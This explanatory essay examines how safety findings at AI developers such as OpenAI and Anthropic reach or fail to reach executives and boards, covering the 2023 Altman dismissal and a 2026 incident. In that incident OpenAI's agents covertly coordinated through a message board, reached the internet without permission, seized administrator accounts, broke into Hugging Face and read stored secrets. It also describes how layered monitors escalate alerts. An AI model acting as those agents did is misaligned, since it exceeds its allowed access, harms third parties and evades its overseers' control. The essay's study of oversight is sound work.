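# How alarming findings inside AI companies reach, or fail to reach, leadership and boards

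## How a finding is meant to travel from staff to the board

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train the most capable AI models, test them for dangerous abilities and watch how they behave in use. Most of what this work reveals is routine, but some is alarming, such as when a model breaks out of its sealed test environment, a safeguard fails, an intruder gets into the company's systems, or a team releases a model without the checks the company had publicly promised. Here, *finding* means anything discovered inside a company that suggests serious danger.

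Employees or monitoring software usually detect a finding first, and for a while perhaps nobody else knows about it. *Escalation* means passing it to someone with more authority to act on it. *Disclosure* means telling people outside the company, such as a regulator, an affected party or the public. People near the top of the company decide what to disclose, so a finding that doesn't reach them stays inside the company unless an employee takes it outside on their own or an outsider discovers the same thing.

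### The steps of the route

At a large developer, a finding travels roughly from a researcher or an automated monitor, through an on-call responder, a team lead, a safety group, the executives and a committee of the board, to the full board. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has put much of its own route in writing.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that addresses Californian and European AI law, lists several ways an incident can surface, including automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator and the press. A researcher who sees something odd must decide whether to raise it, while monitoring software flags whatever crosses a set threshold. OpenAI described its layered monitoring system in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Detectors that use little computing power read the model's internal activity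 at every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. A finding can therefore stop before any human has seen it. Until that summer, the monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which a model could use software tools.

The on-call responder is the employee on duty who assesses an alert and decides what to do first. At OpenAI, a highest-priority alert, for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, now pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says responders may also end the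 experiment outright. The company is also working on software to stop a test when nobody answers the page.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced it to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff concluded that the test did not need to stop. Under the new 30-minute rule, doubt alone is a reason to pause, but only for alerts that the monitor has already put in the top class.

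Team leads can repeat a test, hold back an experiment and find people to investigate. They often also write the summary that everyone above them reads, which may matter more. Their formal powers are one of the less settled parts of the route. In its technical report, OpenAI committed to defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join a response, and who has the right to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. This suggests that responders had lacked clear answers to some of these questions.

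The finding next goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's internal group of safety leaders. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risk, sets out the group's powers, though OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise this version. The SAG reviews the evidence on a model and may recommend release, ask for more testing, or judge the safeguards too weak and propose others. It cannot block a release, and leadership may decide without it; in the framework's words, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the members for a year at a time and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The group depends on specialists for what it reads. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded one such team, the Preparedness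 team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives much of the corresponding work to one person. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), a published policy for managing catastrophic risk, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy, and receives staff reports that the company may be breaking it. On paper, an officer who must approve a release has more power than a group that can only advise. A finding can also stop with that one officer, though the policy provides for other recipients of staff reports.

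At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision under the *Preparedness Framework*, including whether to release a model and how much remaining risk to accept. Executives also control the money and staff for any remedy. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and security for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It became an independent oversight committee under the computer scientist Zico Kolter in September 2024, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices*. The committee can review executives' decisions and require reports from them, and the full board can still reverse a decision or impose a different one.

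Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the SSC can require measures up to and including a halt to a model's release, and that Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had delayed releases. The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the operating company's directors. But a committee can demand a report only on something it already knows about or suspects. The decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework* promise the SSC "visibility into processes" but don't specify any event that requires leadership to notify it. Anthropic, by contrast, says it must promptly tell its board when a staff report of noncompliance is substantiated and involves a material safety risk.

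Staff can also raise concerns through channels that bypass some of these steps. Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation of the *Preparedness Framework* under a separate policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an emergency alerting system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the RSP. How much such a channel helps depends on who receives the report. If the recipient is the executive whose decision is in question, the report has bypassed only the managers below that executive.

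### Telling superiors and telling outsiders

OpenAI's documents treat disclosure outside the company as a separate, later decision. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff first triage, investigate and contain an incident. The company then analyses whether a law requires a report or whether other outreach is advisable. A finding can therefore reach the board without the company telling anyone outside, which is sometimes right, for instance when an investigation shows that a test was faulty. A regulator or journalist may also alert the company to a finding.

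In September 2026 OpenAI added a voluntary process for disclosing cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams, who review it and place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and a case that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, mostly complex cases that involve third parties, take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay publication of the details. An employee who thinks an incident should be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers disagree.

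The deadlines apply only once somebody has flagged a case, and the first batch of six incidents suggests that this may take months. Fried and Sabin write that the earliest incident happened in October, eleven months before publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. Either one of these descriptions is imprecise or OpenAI noticed the October behaviour months after it occurred.

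### Four places where a finding can stop

Suppose that during a test, a model copies a password it has no permission to use, and a monitor flags the event. The finding may then stop at any of four *stall points*.

A finding may fail to reach the board because nobody recognises it. For example, a responder may mistake a log entry for a software fault and close the ticket. In this case, nobody at the company is knowingly concealing anything.

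Somebody may also recognise the finding but not pass it on. A researcher might understand what the model did and discuss it with colleagues, but each assumes that another has told the security team, or nobody wants to delay a release that is a week away.

A finding that does move up may be softened or overruled on the way. A team lead might report only "a minor access issue, now fixed", or an executive might read the full account and decide to go ahead without the board ever hearing of it. An executive who overrules a warning knows about the problem and chooses to proceed, but after enough softening there may be nobody who did both, and everyone at the top can truthfully say they weren't told.

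Finally, the finding may reach the top intact, but no one acts on it. For example, a board committee may hear the full finding and then move to the next agenda item. "The top" means the highest body with authority over the question, so an executive is not the top if a board could reverse the executive's decision.

A finding can stall without anyone having made a mistake. Most alerts in any monitoring system are harmless, and an executive who overrules a safety team may have the better argument. It can also be hard to tell from outside where a finding stalled, because outsiders hear nothing whether nobody recognised it or somebody withheld it. The remedy depends on which happened, since better monitors and training help people recognise danger but do little for an employee who has recognised it and is afraid to speak.

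### Why warnings weaken as they rise

Some of the loss happens without bad faith. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that superiors in a large organisation cannot read everything their subordinates know, so each level has to select and condense. Officials favour information that reflects well on them and trim what does not. Superiors who know this learn to discount what they hear, which is sensible on average but dangerous when a subordinate plainly reports a real emergency. Downs's remedies included overlapping responsibilities, sources outside the hierarchy, and direct contact that bypasses intermediate levels.

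The economist Oliver Williamson gave a formula for how losses accumulate in a hierarchy in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). If only a fraction α of a superior's intentions survives each step down, then αⁿ survives *n* steps, so even a small loss at each step becomes large over enough steps. Williamson used this result to explain why firms do not grow without limit. The formula concerns control passing down the hierarchy, but the same argument applies to information passing up, because managers at the top of a tall hierarchy rely on summaries of summaries.

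People can also be reluctant to pass on news simply because it is bad. In an experiment that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970, participants learned of a telephone message asking another participant to call home about some news. They tended to tell him when the news was good, but when it was bad they were more likely to say only that he should call. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". The messengers were reluctant even though they had not caused the bad news and had no boss to fear. The comparison with an engineer whose job is to report hazards is limited, because the engineer has a duty that these participants lacked and much more to lose.

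*Organizational Silence* (2000), by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, explains silence by looking at whole organisations rather than individuals. It argues that managers who dislike negative feedback, and who believe that they know best or that dissent is disloyal, tend to centralise decisions and neglect channels for criticism. Staff conclude that speaking up is useless or risky, and teach this to newcomers. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but a later interview study by Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) gives it some support. Of the 40 employees interviewed, 85 percent recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise an important concern with a superior. The sample is small, and the figure does not show how often such concerns were well founded.

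Chief executives, like their staff, may withhold information from the people they report to, and *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, offers a model of why. In the model, a board advises the chief executive and also monitors them, which includes stepping in to change a decision. Information from the chief executive improves the board's advice but also makes its intervention more effective. A chief executive who values control therefore weighs better advice against likelier interference, and withholds information if the board is independent enough. The paper concludes that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board, because the chief executive will tell it more.

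The model covers business decisions in general, so applying it to safety findings is an inference. Still, a committee that can halt a release is a board that monitors closely, and a chief executive who does not much want its advice has little reason to share information with it. The model's result depends on the chief executive being free to choose what to reveal. Requiring that certain findings go to the board removes some of that freedom, as does letting staff contact directors directly. The model also leaves out directors' legal duties to keep themselves informed.

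### A worked example

A warning might have to pass through five people to reach the board committee: a researcher, a responder, a team lead, a member of the safety group and an executive. In what sounds like a fairly candid organisation, where each person who receives the warning passes it on with probability 0.8, it would reach the committee with probability 0.8⁵, or about one time in three.

A second route of the same length, with different people who decide independently, would raise the chance that the warning arrives to about 0.55. Each route fails with probability 0.67, so both fail with probability 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45. Greater candour along the original route would do slightly better. If each person passes the warning on with probability 0.9, that route alone delivers it with probability 0.59. Such candour is the aim of *just culture*, a rule for responding to errors that protects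 honest mistakes and reports while still punishing recklessness.

The figure of 0.8 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one at an AI company. Treating the two routes as independent is a bigger assumption. People on both routes work for the same firm, face the same launch dates and may hold the firm's stock, so what silences one route is likely to silence the other. Suppose that half of all warnings are comfortable ones, which each person passes on with probability 0.95, and half are awkward ones, with a probability of 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but a comfortable warning now gets through a single route 77 percent of the time and an awkward one 12 percent. Adding a second route raises the figure for awkward warnings only to 22 percent, even though they are the reason a company would build one.

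The example also covers only whether a warning arrives. A softened warning misleads the committee, and one that arrives after the release may be of little use. Even when a warning is prompt and complete, the committee still has to decide to act on it.

Staff also raise false alarms. Suppose they raise 100 warnings in a year, of which five are serious, and each person passes on a serious warning with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.5. The table gives the average number that would reach the committee.

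| Arrangement | Serious warnings that arrive (of 5) | False alarms that arrive (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| One route, five people | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Two independent routes, five people each | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| One route, three people | 2.6 | 11.9 |
| Everyone passes everything on | 5 | 95 |

Filtering is useful because directors who received all 100 warnings would soon stop reading them carefully. Removing two people from the chain delivers about as many serious warnings as adding a second route, but twice as many false alarms, because each person in the chain also filters out some false alarms. The second route's advantage shrinks as the two routes come to share the same people or the same reasons for keeping quiet.

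## OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023, and what directors say they were not told

In 2022 and 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, but they depended on him for much of what they knew about the company. They dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Four days later OpenAI agreed to take him back. Former directors have since described what they say Altman kept from them, and journalists have added two cases in which a safety review was skipped or misreported.

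The evidence for this is uneven. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave her fullest public account in a podcast interview in May 2024. Much of the detail comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who published a book on Altman in 2025. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. Readers cannot check most of those interviews.

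Some of the people involved have also testified under oath, in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Witnesses risked prosecution if they lied, but the lawyers chose the questions. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's side used testimony from Toner and two former executives to attack Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman misled his directors.

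### A powerful board with few sources of its own

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in 2018. She testified by video that she had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors had a duty to the mission and could remove the chief executive if they judged that the mission required it, but they relied on the company's leaders for the information they needed to make that judgment. McCauley said the directors developed "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies and resistance to oversight.

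The board had nine members at the start of 2023 and six by the autumn, because three left and were not replaced. Three of the six ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were McCauley, Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. When former directors say that "the board" did not know something, they generally mean the independent directors, and the executives on the board often did know.

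The outside directors were also somewhat removed from daily work. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025, Sutskever says he dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023. He saw McCauley at the office about as often as there were board meetings, and he believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. OpenAI's lawyer drew out these answers, presumably to suggest that the directors knew too little to judge Altman. The answers also help explain why the directors might have missed things that were common knowledge at the company.

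### What the directors say they were not told

Toner's best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in the podcast interview, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She later testified to the same effect and said she was used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The same article reports that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. She is hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

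OpenAI's defenders answer that nobody expected ChatGPT's release to matter much. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that the company had treated ChatGPT internally as a "low-key research preview". Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available to software developers since March 2022, so ChatGPT was mostly a new way of using an existing product. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board after the dismissal, and Larry Summers, another new director, made this argument in The Economist in May 2024.

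This is a reasonable defence of a decision made before anyone knew that ChatGPT would become famous. How strong it is depends on what else the board was hearing at the time. The omission would be harder to explain if the chief executive had briefed directors on smaller products, or if a director had asked about upcoming releases, than if the board met rarely and discussed only the budget. The launch matters mainly as evidence of how little the outside directors heard, because a product release is not in itself a finding of danger.

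Toner's next complaint was about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies and which Altman personally owned. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, puts the fund at $175 million and says that directors were surprised to learn who owned it. Toner said that Altman had presented himself to the board as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Hagey reports that a director first learned of the problem at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, after overhearing a guest complain about where the fund's profits went. Directors were eventually told that the arrangement was temporary and had been made for convenience and tax reasons, and OpenAI has said that Altman took no profit from the fund. Even if that is right, directors deciding how far to rely on a chief executive's word would want to know about such an interest.

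Toner also said that Altman had, on several occasions, given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them with almost no way of knowing how well those processes worked or what needed to change. Of her complaints, this is the most important for safety and also the vaguest, since she gave no example in the interview. Hagey reported two episodes that fit it.

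Both involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that reviewed new models and features before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to Hagey, Toner asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the other two were dangerous. But a false assurance can do more harm than saying nothing, because a director who hears that a feature has passed a safety review will usually stop asking about it.

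In the second episode, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before the committee had approved the test. According to Hagey, the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. Accounts of the excerpt differ over how much Altman was to blame. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes only a failure to tell the board. If Microsoft acted alone, it was responsible for the breach, and OpenAI's leaders were responsible for not telling the board.

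The skipped approval in India counts as an alarming finding because a company had broken a safety commitment, and at least one employee recognised it as one. The directors learned of it only because that employee happened to meet one of them and was willing to speak.

### How executives' concerns reached the directors

By the autumn of 2023 the outside directors were also hearing from two senior executives. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not proposed it, because it did not seem feasible while most of the board was, in his view, friendly with Altman. Departures from the board changed that. Sutskever then talked to the three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support what he was telling them.

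On the first page of the resulting 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records that he sent it only to the three independent directors, by self-deleting email, because he worried about leaks. He sent the board a similar memo about Brockman. Asked why he had not sent the first memo to Altman, he said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

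Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever had not checked much of the material with anyone else. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. His source was Murati, who was passing on something from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never spoke to Lightcap. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached the people named in the memo, he said it had not occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several of them, but he did not know whether anyone had done so.

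One part of the memo concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said the model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. The company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, denied having said so. Sutskever included the incident in the memo relying on Murati's screenshots, without asking Kwon about it. He admitted in 2025 that he had not known whether the model went through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, but said that "back then, I thought I knew it."

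Murati's court testimony in May 2026 strengthens this claim. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal clearance. This is the best supported of the safety-related allegations because a participant in the conversation has sworn to it, but it still rests mainly on her account of a conversation between two people. Even Zvi, a critic of Altman, thinks that skipping the review for this model was defensible and that the offence was misquoting the lawyer.

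Warnings usually weaken as they rise through a company, but some of Sutskever's material seems to have grown stronger. One executive made a remark, a second reported it, and Sutskever stated it without qualification in his 52-page memo, though nobody had added evidence. The memo bypassed the people who might have watered it down or corrected it. Sutskever now says that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation", and the directors should have treated his memo that way.

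Murati had tried to raise her concerns with Altman before they reached the board. In Hagey's account, as Zvi summarises it, Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the directors. Sutskever's memo covered the episode in a section titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Altman may have had a more innocent reason, since companies often bring in human resources when two executives fall out. Sutskever had also not spoken to the human resources executive. If Hagey's account is right, though, Altman was discouraging his deputy from talking to the board that supervised him.

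Murati's material helped bring about Altman's removal, but she said in court that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, Khaleej Times reports. She also described him as "creating chaos" and said he had at times deceived her and others.

### Five days in November

The directors moved quickly and in secret because they feared that Altman would turn the board against them if he found out. They had some reason to. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, though McCauley had said no such thing. Sutskever testified that he considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish the paper, and that at one point he had supported asking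 Toner to leave.

On 17 November the board removed Altman as chief executive and director, took away Brockman's seat and made Murati interim chief executive. It gave the public only a short statement about candour and did not tell Murati its reasons. Hagey reports that the directors said little partly to protect her, because so much of their evidence came from her. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. She later said in court that she had feared OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

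Staff threatened to leave in large numbers. Sutskever testified that executives told the directors the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that Toner replied, in effect, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed and soon publicly supported Altman's return. By 21 November the board had agreed to reinstate Altman and make way for new directors, with only D'Angelo keeping a seat. A few weeks later, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI" and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported.

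The directors had promised a source confidentiality and could not explain themselves without exposing her. Boards usually deal with this problem by treating a tip only as a starting point. An investigator collects records and interviews witnesses until the case no longer depends on the original source. The directors believed they had only days, and this kind of investigation takes weeks.

### The WilmerHale review and the case for Altman

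In December 2023 a special committee of the new board, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and read more than 30,000 documents, which gave it more evidence than any journalist has had. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, and the board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

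WilmerHale concluded that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its research, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. The firm found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. Sutskever agreed under oath that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

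Taylor told reporters that the former directors had acted in good faith and that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop. He and Summers rejected Toner's and McCauley's claims in The Economist, and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in their own dealings with him. Altman has said he disagrees significantly with Toner's recollection of events. In March 2024 he apologised for how he had treated a former director, evidently Toner, who he believed was harming the company. At the trial, Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that people he had done business with called him a liar, and Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

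The WilmerHale review is good evidence against the popular story that the directors panicked over a frightening technical advance. Toner also rejects that story. The review supports Altman less on candour than his supporters suggest. It found that the board's public statement "accurately recounted" the directors' reasons, one of which was that Altman had not been candid. This confirms that the directors believed he had not been candid, but the published summary includes no finding on whether they were right. It also leaves out ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, the GPT-4 enhancements and the test in India.

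A breakdown in trust can also involve a safety problem. Suppose a director learns that the chief executive was wrong about which features had passed a safety review. She might have no specific worry about those features but still conclude that she can no longer rely on what he tells her about safety. A lawyer could accurately record her motive as loss of trust, even though her concern was about safety.

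### Filtering, silence and a board without its own sources

The claims about GPT-4's enhancements and the Startup Fund are consistent with Altman filtering what the board heard. In each case he knew, or should have known, the answer to a question that mattered to the directors, and they say he gave them a wrong answer or none. If this account is accurate, the information reached the chief executive but not the board. It is harder to establish whether Altman meant to mislead them. A busy chief executive can repeat a subordinate's mistake about which of three features a committee has approved. Toner herself said that he could always come up with an innocuous explanation for any single case, but the accumulation of cases over years persuaded her.

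The test in India and the executives' complaints look more like failures to escalate. Several people inside OpenAI must have known that Microsoft had skipped the approval, but the directors heard about it from one employee in a hallway. Sutskever was on the board, yet he kept his view of Altman from the independent directors for a year or more. Some concerns did reach directors. In 2023, for example, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent some of them a memo about security.

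In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, a chief executive tells the board less as it becomes more independent. Sutskever, who worked for the chief executive, waited to tell the board more until he thought it had become independent enough to act. A more independent board may therefore hear less from the chief executive and more from the people just below, but it will gain from this only if those people have a safe way to reach it.

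OpenAI's directors had not set up a regular way to find out what was happening inside the company. They learned of the fund from a conversation at a dinner and of the test in India from a chance meeting, so they may have missed other things. A director is known to have asked for the underlying records only once, about the GPT-4 enhancements, and she got an accurate answer. This suggests that regular requests of the same kind, for instance a list of which models and features had gone through the safety committee and which had not, would have caught both lapses without anyone having to inform on the chief executive.

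The board's lack of its own sources is the least disputed of these explanations, since even OpenAI's side of the lawsuit presented the directors as remote from the company. It also does not depend on anyone's honesty, because even if Altman had been fully candid, directors with no independent source could not have known it. Filtering probably happened too. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati have all accused Altman under oath of some form of dishonesty, and they disagreed among themselves about the dismissal, which makes a coordinated story less likely. But their accounts are not fully independent, because Sutskever's material came largely from Murati, and the directors' view of the executives' complaints came largely from Sutskever and Murati.

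### What OpenAI changed

When the board announced the review's findings in March 2024, it also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines and additional committees. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who all had experience running or advising large organisations, joined the board, and Altman returned to it.

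Some of these measures address particular failures. An employee who knew about an unapproved test could now report it through the hotline instead of having to find a director in a hallway, and a stricter conflict policy might have revealed who owned the Startup Fund. But nothing in the announcement required the chief executive to tell directors about a major release or a skipped safety review. A hotline helps only when an employee recognises a problem and decides to report it, whereas a duty to notify would put the burden on the person who already has the information.

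Toner and McCauley were not reassured, and argued in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. Nover reported in *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* that the board formed the Safety and Security Committee that same month to advise it on the risks of powerful AI. Altman, whose candour the previous board had questioned, was one of the committee's first members. He left when it became independent in September 2024, and the reformed committee was in place when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

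## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, where early signals were not passed up

In 2023, OpenAI's directors had no regular source of information inside the company. In 2026, information stopped at a much lower level. Staff noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know enough to connect the signs.

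OpenAI was training the models and testing them on hacking exercises. Working as agents, the models found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the exercises, and by 19 July they had also taken control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

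Most of the public evidence about who noticed what comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August, a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had little reason to invent warnings it had missed, so the dates are probably accurate. Gaps in its account are harder to judge because the outside investigators did not examine how staff responded. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, kept to seven agreed questions, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI's response was outside the review's scope.

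### What staff saw, and when

Agents left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI mentions this in one sentence of its account of May and does not say which team it was, how many people knew, or whether any of them told a manager.

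The timing mattered because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the intrusion, while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that produced the model, and the company thinks that training reinforced the behaviour. Anyone who had understood the May sighting could have closed the route or changed the training before the hacking tests began.

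On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. According to OpenAI, the staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". The company does not say whom they advised, or whether anyone above them considered stopping the run.

The on-call staff may have seen only part of the problem. The evening before, agents had gained administrator rights over the shared internal service that carried their messages and created administrator accounts for themselves. OpenAI writes that responders found an unauthorised account on 5 July, after a later alert, and mentions no such discovery in June. Tests of hacking ability also produce suspicious network activity by design, so staff who traced an alert to such a test could easily have assumed the test fully explained it. Whether their decision was reasonable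 depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI's report gives no figure.

Late on 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders opened a security incident. They found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the service offline that day and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker, on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

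This was a fast response to a software flaw, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or what the communication between agents meant. On-call staff had known about the board for eight days, and the internal team had known for almost six weeks. The repair blocked the route to administrator rights and, as a side effect, erased the agents' messages. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day.

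Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a letter to Altman that evaluations "were allowed to continue" after both alerts. That is accurate for June, but in July the tests apparently stopped for about two days. OpenAI restarted them after repairing the software, without addressing the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI did not notice the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Someone who knew about both the May and June sightings would have had good reason to ask whether OpenAI's agents were responsible.

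The alert that led to a full response came at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and it reported that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

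### The delays and the stall points

The table shows the number of days from each signal to the agents' first confirmed command on a Hugging Face server (11 July) and to the alert that set off the full response (19 July). The date of the May sighting is approximate.

| Signal | Who had it | Days before the break-in | Days before the 19 July alert | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | 46 | 54 | Not recognised as serious, or not passed on |
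| 27 June | On-call responders | 14 | 22 | Not recognised as serious; the message board not passed on |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | 6 | 14 | Recognised as a software break-in, but not as agents working together |
| 19 July | Incident responders | None (8 days after) | 0 | Did not stop; public disclosure two days later |

OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. This shows it could disclose quickly, but not that it would have done so without outside pressure. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had evidence that pointed to an OpenAI server, so it might well have identified the source on its own.

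The May sighting is the hardest to assign to a stall point. OpenAI writes in its summary that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood", which suggests that the team failed to recognise the danger. Yet someone evidently recognised that the internet access broke the rules of the exercise. From OpenAI's account, it is also possible that the team understood more than it passed on, or that it raised the matter with a manager who set it aside.

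The on-call staff in June understood fairly accurately what the agents were doing but judged that the test could continue. This was mainly a failure to recognize the problem, but also a failure to pass the information on, at least to the people who needed it. Responders can record an event where others will see it even if they consider it harmless, yet eight days later the leaders handling the next incident did not know about the message board.

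By 5 July the leaders had a correct account of the damage to the software, but people elsewhere in the company had the context that would have changed how they understood it. A finding can seem less alarming for this reason even if nobody plays it down. Each group had information that looked manageable, and only someone with information from several groups could see that agents were repeatedly getting past their restrictions and helping one another to do it.

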